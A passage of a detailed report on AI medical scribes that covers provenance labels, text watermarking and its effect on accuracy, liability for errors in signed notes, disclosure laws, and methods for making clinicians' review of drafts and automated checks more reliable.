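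- If it kept full recordings of a small sample of visits, with patients' consent, it could measure the scribe's error rate, but most individual disputes would remain unsolvable.

Keeping the linked passages seems the best default, because they contain little that isn't already in the note. Keeping a sample as well would make it possible to measure how common omissions are.

The conflict also applies to Provenance. A scribe's input includes the transcript, so a Provenance entry that stored the full input would keep the conversation after the service had deleted the original. HL7 warns that such inputs may be sensitive and need protection. If the entry only referred to the transcript, that transcript would no longer exist after 30 days.

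### Where marks get lost

Clinicians often see more about a draft's origin while they review it than anyone sees afterwards. Abridge, for example, shows the transcript beside the draft. *Beyond Epic EHR API Documentation*, from the smaller company Aduvera, describes a scribe that cites the recording for each segment of the draft. After checking the citations, the clinician pastes the finished note into Epic, but the citations stay in Aduvera's app.

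A direct connection between the scribe and the record system can still lose the labels or formatting that mark AI-generated text. *AI Scribe Integration Failure Modes Across OpenEMR, Epic, and Oracle Health*, by CapMinds, a company that sells such connections, summarises what the two largest systems it covers accept. Epic's public FHIR interface files a clinical note as plain text, which has no colours or highlighting. Oracle's interface ignores any field it doesn't support, so a scribe could receive confirmation that a note was filed even though Oracle had not stored its AI label. Oracle also converts some formatted notes to another file type, which may remove formatting.

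Edit histories have a similar problem. When a scribe files a note on a clinician's behalf, Oracle's interface accepts it only as a final document, so the clinician has to correct it beforehand, usually in the scribe's app. The record system's history then begins with the approved text, and only the scribe company has evidence of what the draft said.

The table shows what would usually happen to each kind of mark. The exact result depends on the products involved.

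| Mark | Copy and paste | Filing as plain text | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer in words | Kept if the clinician copies it | Kept | Kept |
| Highlighting on a sentence | Often lost | Lost | Kept if the printout includes it |
| Source link | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
| FHIR label on the note | Lost | Kept only if the record system stores it | Lost unless the page shows it |
| Provenance | Lost | Needs separate transfer | Lost |

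A label written into the text itself is the crudest mark but the most durable. For the few lines that matter most, an AI scribe could write "Stable angina (AI suggestion, not confirmed)" in the draft. The label would remain when the note was converted to plain text or printed, and the GP would have to delete it deliberately to remove it.

Provenance is easy to lose, even between systems that use FHIR, because it is separate from the resource it describes. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) suggests using the AI label as a cue to search for Provenance, requesting the resource and its Provenance together, or storing Provenance inside the resource. Software can also catch some losses by reading a note back after filing it. CapMinds recommends this for checking details such as the author and date, and the same check could include the AI label.

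Patients often read their notes on a website. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, proposes a way to mark AI involvement in a single part of a web page. A patient portal could use it to label one paragraph of a note, but the proposal is still a draft, and the record system would first need to send the portal data on which parts of the note involved AI.

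### Watermarks hidden in the words

Watermarking puts the mark in the choice of words, so it survives copying and printing. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarking as the leading way to comply. A scribe built on a watermarked model would produce watermarked notes even if the scribe's maker never asked for them.

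A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a common watermarking method called KGW, the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the tokens at random into a green half and a red half. It then multiplies the probability of each green token by the same factor and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 100%. A reader notices nothing unusual, but someone with the key can recreate the division at each step and count the green tokens. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text should be green, and the share is higher in watermarked text.

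If a watermark raises the share of green tokens to 75%, a 200-token note would have 150 green tokens instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √200 / 2, or about 7, so 150 is 7.1 standard deviations above the expected count. A detector that flags anything more than 2.3 standard deviations above it would wrongly flag about one human-written text in 100.

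Editing weakens the signal in two ways. A word that the clinician types is green only half the time, and it changes the context for the next token, so that token's colour becomes random too. The table applies this to a few cases, treating each word as one token and assuming that the edits are scattered through the note.

| Text | Expected green tokens without a watermark | Green tokens with the watermark | Standard deviations above chance |
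|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 100 | 150 | 7.1 |
| 200 words, 18 changed | 100 | 141 | 5.8 |
| 200 words, 60 changed | 100 | 120 | 2.8 |
| 27 words, unedited | 13.5 | 20.25 | 2.6 |
| 2 words, unedited | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The median edit in Taylor and colleagues' study changed 9% of the words, or 18 words in a 200-word note, so a watermark could survive typical editing of a long note. The scribe's 27-word draft about chest tightness would barely pass the watermark test even unedited. "Stable angina" is far too short to test, since two unwatermarked words would both be green a quarter of the time. A watermark can therefore show that AI probably wrote much of a note, but not that AI supplied the diagnosis.

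Experiments also suggest that watermarks are harder to detect in short medical texts. In *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025), Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues detected the KGW watermark in more than 99% of a medical model's texts of about 200 tokens. For summaries of under 100 tokens, the rate was 57%, and with two other models it was 33% and 9%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Rieff and colleagues consider the study's methods unsound, partly because the prompts were not in the format intended for the models.

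### Can a watermark make a note less accurate?

A watermark can do harm when only one word is right. Suppose a model gives the correct next token in a drug name a 95% probability and divides the remaining 5% equally between green and red alternatives. If the correct token is red and the watermark multiplies green probabilities by 7.4, the correct token's share falls to 82%. A slightly less likely word is usually a harmless synonym in everyday prose, but in a prescription it could name another drug or one that doesn't exist.

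Rieff and colleagues tested five watermarking methods on 18 open models, using medical exam questions, some of which included images. They made each watermark strong enough for a detector to find it in at least 99% of answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. Most models chose the right answer about as often as they did without a watermark, but their explanations often got worse. When the SynthID watermark was applied to Phi-4, a model of modest size, accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 78.2%, but the share of questions with a correct answer and at least one flaw in the explanation rose from 11.4% to 26.3%.

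Some of the new errors would be easy to spot, such as "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels, but a clinician skimming a draft could easily miss others. One model changed *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, a common skin bacterium, to *Streptococcus epidermidis*, and another error turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "pentaprazole".

An AI model did most of the judging, and a physician checked 650 of the texts. They agreed well on invented terms but only moderately on real terms used wrongly. The results also varied greatly between models and watermarking methods. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) kept its accuracy with all five watermarks, while two medical models of the same size each did badly with at least one. The DipMark method, which is designed to leave the model's word choices unchanged on average, caused the least damage.

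These were exam answers from models that a hospital could run itself, and leading scribes may use larger models that watermarking disrupts less. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on clinical notes. The most encouraging result was that, in models that reason at length before they answer, watermarking only the final answer had no measurable effect on quality. Watermarking the reasoning as well made their output 36% to 69% longer at the highest strength and their terminology less precise. A scribe could likewise watermark only the note, but a note contains many more drug names and doses than an exam answer, so the scribe's maker would need to test this first.

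## Who is responsible for an error in a signed note, and what must be disclosed?

Professional regulators hold the clinician who signed a note responsible for errors in it. A court could also find the health service or the scribe's supplier liable. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, so it is unclear how judges would divide the blame. The main disclosure laws mostly concern what clinicians must tell patients about AI, and none requires a visible label in the medical record.

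### A wrong drug in the record

Suppose a woman with asthma sees her GP about a flare-up. The GP says she will prescribe prednisolone, a steroid, and enters the prescription correctly. But the scribe's draft note says "propranolol", a heart drug that can trigger a severe asthma attack, and the GP signs it without noticing the error. Two months later, another doctor at the practice reads the note, assumes propranolol is one of the patient's usual medicines and prescribes it. The patient has an asthma attack and spends a week in hospital.

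To win a negligence claim against the GP, the patient generally has to prove that the GP owed her a duty of care, that the GP's work fell below the required standard, and that this caused her injury. The duty is obvious, and the standard is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation, so a mistake is not automatically negligent. According to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, failing to document important information accurately can fall below the standard. Courts have also accepted that poor documentation caused an injury, for example when it led to surgery on the wrong part of the body.

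If the GP signed the note without reading it, she would be hard to defend. If she read it and overlooked one word, her lawyer could argue that a reasonably careful doctor might have done the same, since most physicians in the patient-message simulation missed each planted error. The patient's lawyer would reply that careful doctors check drug names first. *'Little oversight'* (Attwooll, 2026) quotes Sean Stevens of the Australian GPs' college, who advises doctors to read all of a scribe's output and to concentrate on medicines, doses, treatments, and "left and right". Showing that many doctors skim their notes would not help the GP much, because a court can decide that a common practice is careless.

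The second doctor may share the blame, because any doctor should know that propranolol is dangerous for people with asthma. Courts can divide fault between several people.

### What the health service and the supplier answer for

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the patient would often claim against the practice or hospital. In England, a state-backed scheme covers clinical negligence by NHS GPs, so a GP would not normally pay compensation herself. She could still have to answer to her employer or regulator.

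The health service could also be negligent itself, for example if it bought the scribe without testing it, gave clinicians no training, or booked so many patients that nobody had time to read the drafts. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommend a pilot, central approval of products, new training after each update, deadlines for reviewing notes, and audits that continue after the pilot. If a hospital had done none of this, a patient's lawyer could use these recommendations to show what a careful hospital would have done.

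The supplier's contract is with the health service, so it has no direct relationship with the patient. Castro (2026), an American physician, complains in the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation* that vendors disclaim responsibility for what their models produce. These disclaimers can decide whether the supplier or the health service pays, but they generally don't bind a patient who never agreed to them.

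The patient could argue that the supplier designed or tested the scribe carelessly, or she could bring a product liability claim. Megan Prictor, an Australian health law researcher, lists consumer product safety law among the laws that already apply to scribes. In a typical product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new EU directive treats it as one, and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

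The supplier's best defence would probably be that it told clinicians to check every note. It could also argue that no scribe is perfect and that a very rare drug error does not make the product defective. That argument would be weaker if the scribe was a medical device and the supplier had sold it without the required approval.

If the GP, the practice and the supplier all acted reasonably, the patient might get no compensation. A no-fault scheme compensates patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has one that covers injuries caused by treatment.

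### Why missing provenance counts against the clinician

At least five different events could have put "propranolol" in the signed note.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it | Who made the original error |
|---|---|---|
| The GP said "propranolol" by mistake | Audio | The GP |
| The speech recognition software misheard "prednisolone" | Audio and transcript | The scribe |
| The language model changed the drug while writing the draft | Transcript and draft | The scribe |
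| The GP chose the wrong drug while editing | Draft and edit history | The GP |
| The scribe copied a mistake from an old note | A source link to that note | Whoever wrote the old note |

In all five cases, the GP signed a note with the wrong drug in it. A claim against her can therefore rely on the note alone, while a claim against the supplier needs the draft, the transcript or the audio. If these no longer exist, the GP is much easier to blame than the supplier, whatever happened.

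The audio and transcript may well have been deleted by the time a patient makes a claim. The American network that Aslim and colleagues studied deletes both after 30 days. In this example the injury happened after two months, and patients in England generally have three years to start a claim. The GP might have only the prescription she wrote that day to show that she had said "prednisolone".

McDonald (2026), writing for the Australian insurer MDA National, says that AI-generated notes count as reviewed and approved by the clinician once they are in the patient's record, even if the clinician never checked them.

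### What professional bodies require

The rules in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are very similar. Ahpra, the agency that registers Australian health practitioners, says in its guidance *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* that clinicians who use a scribe must check that its records are accurate and relevant, even if the TGA has approved the product. In one of Ahpra's *Case studies*, a scribe adds a plausible diagnosis, much like "Stable angina", to a note and a referral letter. The practitioner is responsible for the record and for deciding whether to accept the diagnosis.

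The Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) tells doctors in New South Wales, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." It says they must check for errors every time, and that there is "no safe point" after which they can trust the scribe without a review.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. Medical Protection (2026), which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, adds that notes must not omit potentially relevant information. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, applies its usual professional standards when doctors use AI, according to a summary by the software company iatroX.

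Tandem Health (2026), which sells a scribe and has an obvious interest in reassuring clinicians, tells those in Britain that the two largest indemnity providers will support them if they check, edit and sign off every AI-generated note. The condition matters more than the reassurance, because a GP who signed notes unread might not be able to count on that support.

Doctors Manitoba, a Canadian doctors' association, reminds its members that the provincial regulator holds them responsible for their documentation whether they, an AI scribe or a human assistant wrote the first draft. The United States has no single equivalent because each state licenses its own doctors, but federal Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign entries in the record.

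The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) sets a slightly more lenient standard, requiring doctors to check AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable" before adding it to a record. It is clearly practicable to read every drug name, but not to replay a 15-minute recording after each visit. This wording could help a doctor who read the note properly but missed an error that only the audio would have revealed.

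### Does sign-off blame the wrong person?

Ahpra also expects clinicians to understand the scribe they use. At a minimum, clinicians should review information about how its developers trained it, which populations the developers tested it on, and when not to use it. They or their organisations should also test the product before using it with patients.

Australian clinicians may be unable to get that information. The TGA's 2025 review found that some developers wanted health-care providers to validate the output of the systems they chose, but limited access to information about the training and testing data. *Off the Record*, a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, found that none of the Australian-based vendors it reviewed disclosed which AI models their scribes used.

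A local test of a scribe can also miss serious errors. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3% of drafts. If a practice tested a scribe with that error rate on 20 consultations, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the drafts had such an error, and even a careful practice could conclude that the scribe was safe.

Critics can therefore argue that sign-off shifts the blame to the person least able to detect a faulty product. The supplier can run thousands of test recordings, compare errors across customers and correct the software for everyone, while the GP sees only her own drafts and can't change the model. Relying on her signature may also make the supplier less careful. The TGA found that some developers did not think software posed a meaningful risk when a human was "in the loop".

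The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she was in the room and the supplier was not. The supplier cannot know which drug the GP intended to prescribe and, if the audio is unclear, cannot be sure which drug she named. Doctors would also have less reason to read their notes if they were not responsible for them. Many doctors choose to use a scribe and benefit from the time it saves, although others use one because their employer wants them to.

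These arguments concern different failures. The GP is better placed than the supplier to notice that this note names the wrong drug. But if the scribe confused prednisolone with propranolol once in every 500 asthma visits, she would probably see it as an isolated mistake, while the supplier could find the pattern. It is reasonable to hold the GP responsible for reading the note, the supplier for measuring and disclosing how often its product makes errors, and the health service for giving the GP enough time to check. Digital Rights Watch similarly wants vendors, practices and clinicians to share accountability.

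Even a doctor who was in the room can miss an error. One who relies on an interpreter, for example, can't tell when the scribe has repeated the interpreter's mistake. Telling doctors that "only you" are responsible may be good advice about their professional duties, but it is a poor description of who should pay when a patient is harmed.

Regulators haven't fully settled their rules on responsibility. Australia's therapeutic goods law applies to manufacturers and sponsors of medical devices, and respondents to the TGA's review doubted that it could assign responsibility properly when an AI system's output broke the law. The TGA agreed that the wording needed further review.

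### What patients must be told

The most common duty is to get consent before recording. According to Mondaq's *Transforming healthcare*, Australian state and territory laws prohibit recording a conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and Ahpra warns that clinicians who do so may be committing a crime. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, reports that several US states now require explicit consent for recording and processing medical visits with AI. Asking for consent lets the patient know that a scribe will be listening, but it doesn't help a later reader of the note work out where "propranolol" came from.

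California law requires health-care organisations to include a disclaimer in AI-generated messages to patients, along with instructions for contacting a human, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The law covers messages about a patient's health, not administrative matters such as appointments, and exempts any message that a licensed health-care provider has read and reviewed. UC San Diego Health goes further than the law requires by labelling AI-drafted replies even after a physician has edited them.

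The exemption sensibly rewards organisations for having a clinician check each message, but it rests on the assumption that review makes disclosure unnecessary. California's law would not have required a disclaimer on any of the faulty replies that physicians sent in the patient-message simulation, including those that missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis.

Other states regulate particular uses of AI. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records that AI creates. The law would probably apply to a scribe that suggests diagnoses, but not to one that only summarises. In Illinois, therapists who record or transcribe sessions with AI must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent.

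The table compares these laws with the federal and European rules.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they learn | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI messages | Patients | AI generated this message, unless a clinician reviewed it | In force |
| Texas's law on AI in diagnosis | Patients | The practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | In force |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapy clients | AI will record or transcribe the session, and why | In force |
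| US certification rule (HTI-1) | Users of record software | How developers built and tested a predictive tool | In force until December 28 |
| EU AI Act, marking | Anyone with a suitable detector | AI generated this text | Applies to new systems since August |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Users of high-risk systems | How to monitor the system and its limits | Not yet in force for medical devices |

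None of these rules would have put a visible mark beside "propranolol". Some cover telling the patient that AI is in use, and others cover giving the clinician information about the product. The EU's marking rule comes closest, because a machine-readable mark could end up in the note. But a mark spread across a text can't identify the origin of one word, as the watermark calculation showed.

### The end of the American model card rule

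The HTI-1 rule requires certified record software to give the 31 details, often called a model card, about its predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users had to be able to see a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

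The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, has repealed this part of it. The replacement, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display the details, keep them up to date, or follow the rule's requirements for managing the tools' risks.

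ONC listened to some objections. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria (California Attorney General, 2026) but eventually removed 14. It still went ahead with ending the requirement for model cards, which the Attorney General's letter compared to nutrition labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on that proposal opposed it.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The first point is probably right, because a GP reading a draft needs to know whether she said "propranolol", which she can't learn from a model card.

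Nonalgorithmic replies that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy AI tools and monitor their safety. They could also have mattered in court, because a patient's lawyer could compare the performance a developer reported with what happened in practice. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals demand the same information in their contracts, and again with each model update.

The repeal may make less difference for AI scribes than for other tools. HTI-1 required details only about predictive tools that the record software's maker supplied. An AI scribe from a separate company that only wrote summaries would usually not have been covered.

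### Europe's rules on oversight and labels

The TGA cites Europe as a place where the law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor it, interpret its output and override it. The Act also states that these people need to be aware of automation bias. The supplier therefore bears part of a burden that the professional guidance places almost entirely on the clinician.

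The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. That could include a scribe with a diagnostic feature, but a scribe that isn't a medical device usually wouldn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. Those requirements won't apply to medical devices before August 2027.

The Act requires visible labels on AI-generated text only if someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Medical notes are not public, so the requirement does not cover them. Published text is also exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The EU and California therefore both let human review replace disclosure to the reader.

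### What belongs in the legal record

The medical record is also a legal document, so health services have to decide how much of a scribe's output to include. The lawyers at Epstein Becker Green favour separating reviewed notes, drafts and system logs. Jim Flynn argues that "excess AI artifacts" make the clinician's reasoning harder to follow. Alaap Shah wants organisations to be able to use the separate files to show that they managed the risks of AI responsibly.

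For the woman with asthma, the medical record would contain the signed note with "propranolol". The draft and the transcript, in which the GP said "prednisolone", would be subject to a retention policy. Separate technical files would record which version of the scribe wrote the draft. An advantage of this approach is that a doctor treating her would have a short note to read.

The weakness is that the health service decides how long to keep the drafts. Under Flynn's test, the service could conclude that the draft neither informed nor documented a clinical decision, because the GP had chosen prednisolone before the draft existed. It could then delete the draft early. That might reduce the service's exposure to lawsuits, but it would remove the GP's best evidence that the error came from the scribe. The service might also need that evidence to recover money from the supplier.

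Separate storage wouldn't keep the files from a court, which can generally order a party to hand over relevant documents wherever they are stored. It would be fairer to keep the draft, the edit history and the linked parts of the transcript until the patient can no longer sue.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which AI outputs their staff reversed and how long each review took. Its example is Medicare, the US health insurance programme, which is testing AI to decide whether treatments qualify for payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. These figures are public only because a campaign group sued for the records.

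Castro wants audit trails that demonstrate "meaningful engagement" by the clinician, which some clinicians will dislike. Such a trail would protect a GP who spent two minutes on each note but count against one who signed a long note after four seconds.

### Lawsuits and disciplinary cases

The lack of public malpractice cases over scribe errors is weak evidence that the errors are harmless. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that this "doesn't mean there are zero" cases, since malpractice suits take a long time to move through the courts. Scribes have been in wide use for only a few years, and many claims end in confidential settlements.

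Some AI cases may also go unrecognised and uncounted. If the woman with asthma sued, her lawyer would see a note with the wrong drug and the GP's signature. Unless someone disclosed that an AI scribe had written the note, the case would look like an ordinary documentation error.

There also appears to be no public disciplinary ruling over a scribe's error, although the British law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that professionals who don't verify AI output risk disciplinary action, referral to their regulator and negligence claims. The closest case is an employment dispute in Avant's *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, which began with a misfiled letter rather than a false statement by the scribe. A trainee doctor in Australia had been using an AI scribe for consultation notes and ChatGPT for other medical documents. The trainee uploaded a referral letter to the wrong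 patient's record, noticed the mistake and asked the practice manager how to correct it, which led the employer to discover the use of AI.

Patients have sued over privacy, which is a separate issue from medical mistakes. In a proposed class action filed in November 2025, a patient accused Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, of recording visits with an AI scribe without consent. The complaint also alleges that his notes said he had agreed to the recording, although nobody had asked him.

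## What makes clinician review more reliable?

Clinicians will probably catch more errors if they check a draft for specific things than if they read it for anything wrong. The evidence is mostly indirect, since it comes from diagnosis exercises, hospital summaries and tests of AI checkers rather than from doctors signing notes written by AI scribes. Most ways to improve review also take up some of the time a scribe saves.

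### Deciding before the AI does

A clinician who forms her own opinion before seeing a diagnostic suggestion can compare the two. If she sees the suggestion first, her opinion may shift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested showing an AI's opinion to 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, either before or after they gave their own. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For 27 physicians, a customised version of GPT-4 gave its diagnoses and recommended next steps at the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The software could also show both groups a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

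Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% after a second opinion from the AI and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

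This result doesn't mean that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. Anchoring on the AI's answers would tend to raise physicians' scores, because the AI working alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Anchoring on a wrong answer would lower their scores, but the researchers did not plant wrong answers to test this. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%.

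Answering first may also take longer. The second-opinion group spent about 11.5 minutes on each case, and the other group spent about 10.5. The difference was not statistically significant until the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds.

The AI was also susceptible to anchoring, which made its second opinion less independent when it was given the physician's diagnoses first. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that when the AI answered first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. This rose to 48% when the AI was given the physician's answers first, even though it was instructed to disregard them.

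In the chest-tightness example, the GP could dictate "possible angina, awaiting ECG" before she opens the draft. This takes a few seconds, gives the scribe something to put under "Assessment", and gives later readers an opinion she formed herself. But if the suggestion feature used a transcript containing her words, it might repeat them. The software would have to leave her dictation out of the transcript it uses for suggestions, and hide those suggestions until she had entered her own assessment.

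### Accepting suggestions one at a time

Another remedy is to keep suggestions in a separate panel and add one to the note only when the clinician accepts it. If she overlooks a suggestion, it stays out of the note, which still accurately reflects what she decided. When "Stable angina" is already in the draft, a GP who overlooks it leaves the patient with a recorded diagnosis of heart disease.

The drawback is that clinicians may also leave out good suggestions. In the lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues, physicians received the AI's treatment plan as a separate document and wrote their own plan. The AI's plans scored 19 points higher out of 100 than the plans physicians wrote with its help for the same 40 cases and in the same format, even though the AI's plans were shorter. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system, but the gap suggests that physicians left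 out a lot of useful content. They might have used more of it if they could have accepted each item with a click.

Hospitals can also keep whole drafts separate. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a 10-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which AI-written hospital summaries arrived by email overnight. The 11 senior doctors on the unit could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded that such a system could be used with minimal safety risk, but they relied on the doctors' own reports, which would not include errors the doctors overlooked.

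Clinicians could accept suggestions individually without spending much time if there were only a few per patient. Four suggestions for each of 26 patients, at five seconds each, would take about nine minutes a day. An "accept all" button would save most of that time, but it would also remove most of the protection that comes from considering each suggestion separately.

### A checklist for the likeliest errors

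AI scribes' errors cluster in a few parts of the note, so a doctor with little time could check those parts first. The checklist below is based on errors from earlier examples.

| Part of the note | Question before signing | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Is this what the patient told me? | An aspirin allergy nobody mentioned |
| Medicines and doses | Is this the drug and dose I meant? | Propranolol instead of prednisolone |
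| Examination | Did I examine this myself? | A physical examination during a telephone call |
| Plan | Has this happened, or is it still to be done? | An ECG that the patient has yet to book |
| Diagnosis | Did I make this diagnosis? | "Stable angina" |

The first four questions cover about a third of the verified findings that Fox and colleagues counted in their study of three scribes. The question about diagnoses raises this to about 40%, because it should also prompt the doctor to look for a diagnosis she stated but the note left out. If the scribe gets the patient's identity and the date from the record, the five questions cover just over half of the remaining findings. A doctor could still overlook some of the errors the questions point to.

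In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) also advises doctors to check medicines and diagnoses first. This is the opinion of an analyst at a medical billing company, not a research finding. A fixed list could also lead doctors to read the rest of the note less carefully.

A checklist would probably take little time. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot answered four questions about errors in each draft they assessed, which took a median of 38 seconds. That would add about 13 minutes to a day with 20 notes, on top of the time spent reading them. But the researchers asked each physician to assess 20 drafts, and the median physician assessed only 11, despite regular reminders. A checklist would probably work better as part of the screen where doctors sign the note than as a separate form.

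None of the five questions would reveal that the father's heart attack is missing. Before opening the draft, the GP could write down two or three important facts, such as "stairs, taking the lift, father's heart attack at 52", and then check the draft for each one. The same approach helps AI checkers find omissions, which is a reason to test it with doctors but doesn't show that it works for them.

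### Do source links help?

Source links make it quicker to check a doubtful sentence. After piloting AI-written hospital summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in the summaries to the original clinical note. Becker's Hospital Review reports the change but not whether clinicians then caught more errors. The hospital was also planning a randomised trial of the tool to measure note quality and the time clinicians spend on notes. The trial could isolate the effect of the links only if one group used the tool without them.

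A link helps only if the doctor opens it, and she has little reason to when the sentence seems plausible. At five seconds per link, checking all 29 sentences of a typical note would take almost two and a half minutes, or 48 minutes for 20 notes. Checking only the six or so sentences that a checklist points to would take about 30 seconds per note.

Links can also be falsely reassuring, as some citations were in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. A doctor who opens the link for a diagnosis should check whether anyone made that diagnosis, not just whether the linked passage is consistent with it.

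### Checking what the note says

Software can check a note much faster than a person can. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI systems that judge other AI systems' work, describes a system that rated a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker that compares a text with the patient's record. It works in four steps:

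1. It splits the text into separate statements.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way.
3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
4. A language model decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it, or do not address it, and explains why.

In one example, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors put a patient on a breathing tube. The record showed they had done it for a procedure, so the checker marked the statement as unsupported.

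To test the checker, clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by AI and some by doctors. HLTH (2026) reports that in the published version of the study, the checker agreed with the clinicians' judgement 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

These figures don't establish that the checker is better than a doctor, because its answers were compared with the majority view of several clinicians, which is more consistent than one clinician's opinion. Agreement in the 2025 version also varied with the type of statement, at 92.7% for whole sentences from AI summaries and 88.8% for shorter claims. The lower figure is almost exactly the rate at which clinicians agreed with each other on those claims.

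Overall agreement can also look high because most statements in AI summaries are supported. If 90% were supported, software that approved every statement would be right 90% of the time but catch no errors. Unsupported statements are harder to judge, and clinicians often disagree about them. When at least one clinician called a statement unsupported, agreement among clinicians was only 31% to 34%.

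Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the checker treats everything in the record as true. If an old note wrongly said that the man with chest tightness had angina, the checker could find support for "Stable angina". It also could not confirm a symptom he mentioned for the first time that day. A checker for scribes therefore needs the transcript as well as the record, and should show which one supports each statement.

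### Finding what the note leaves out

Checking each statement in a note can't reveal an omission, because an omission leaves no statement to check. Developers often try to solve this by giving an AI judge the transcript and the note and asking whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

Researchers created 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one with a single fact omitted, added or altered. They tested eight versions of an AI judge on these pairs. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact had been omitted, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

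In practice, a judge sees one note with no intact copy to compare it with, which makes omissions harder to detect. The judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Another flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact ones. Changing the instructions, asking eight times and using software to improve the prompt did not make the judges usable.

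A list of specific questions worked better than the open question. For the man with chest tightness, a checker would first list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It would then check the note for each fact separately, using questions such as "Does the note record the father's heart attack at 52?" Each question gives the model a specific omission to look for.

The list has to be selective, because good notes leave out a lot of what people say. A simple version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any were missing, which led it to flag 98.7% of intact notes. Fox and colleagues got usable results from two other versions. One works in separate steps and flags a note only if a fact it has graded as critical is missing. The other gives a model one long instruction to list and check the facts, and allows it time to reason.

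The last two rows of the table show their results applied to a doctor with 20 notes a day, assuming that 18% of the notes have an omission, as in Taylor and colleagues' pilot.

| | Separate steps | One long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Approximate cost per note | 50 cents | 5 cents |
| What the doctor sees | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |
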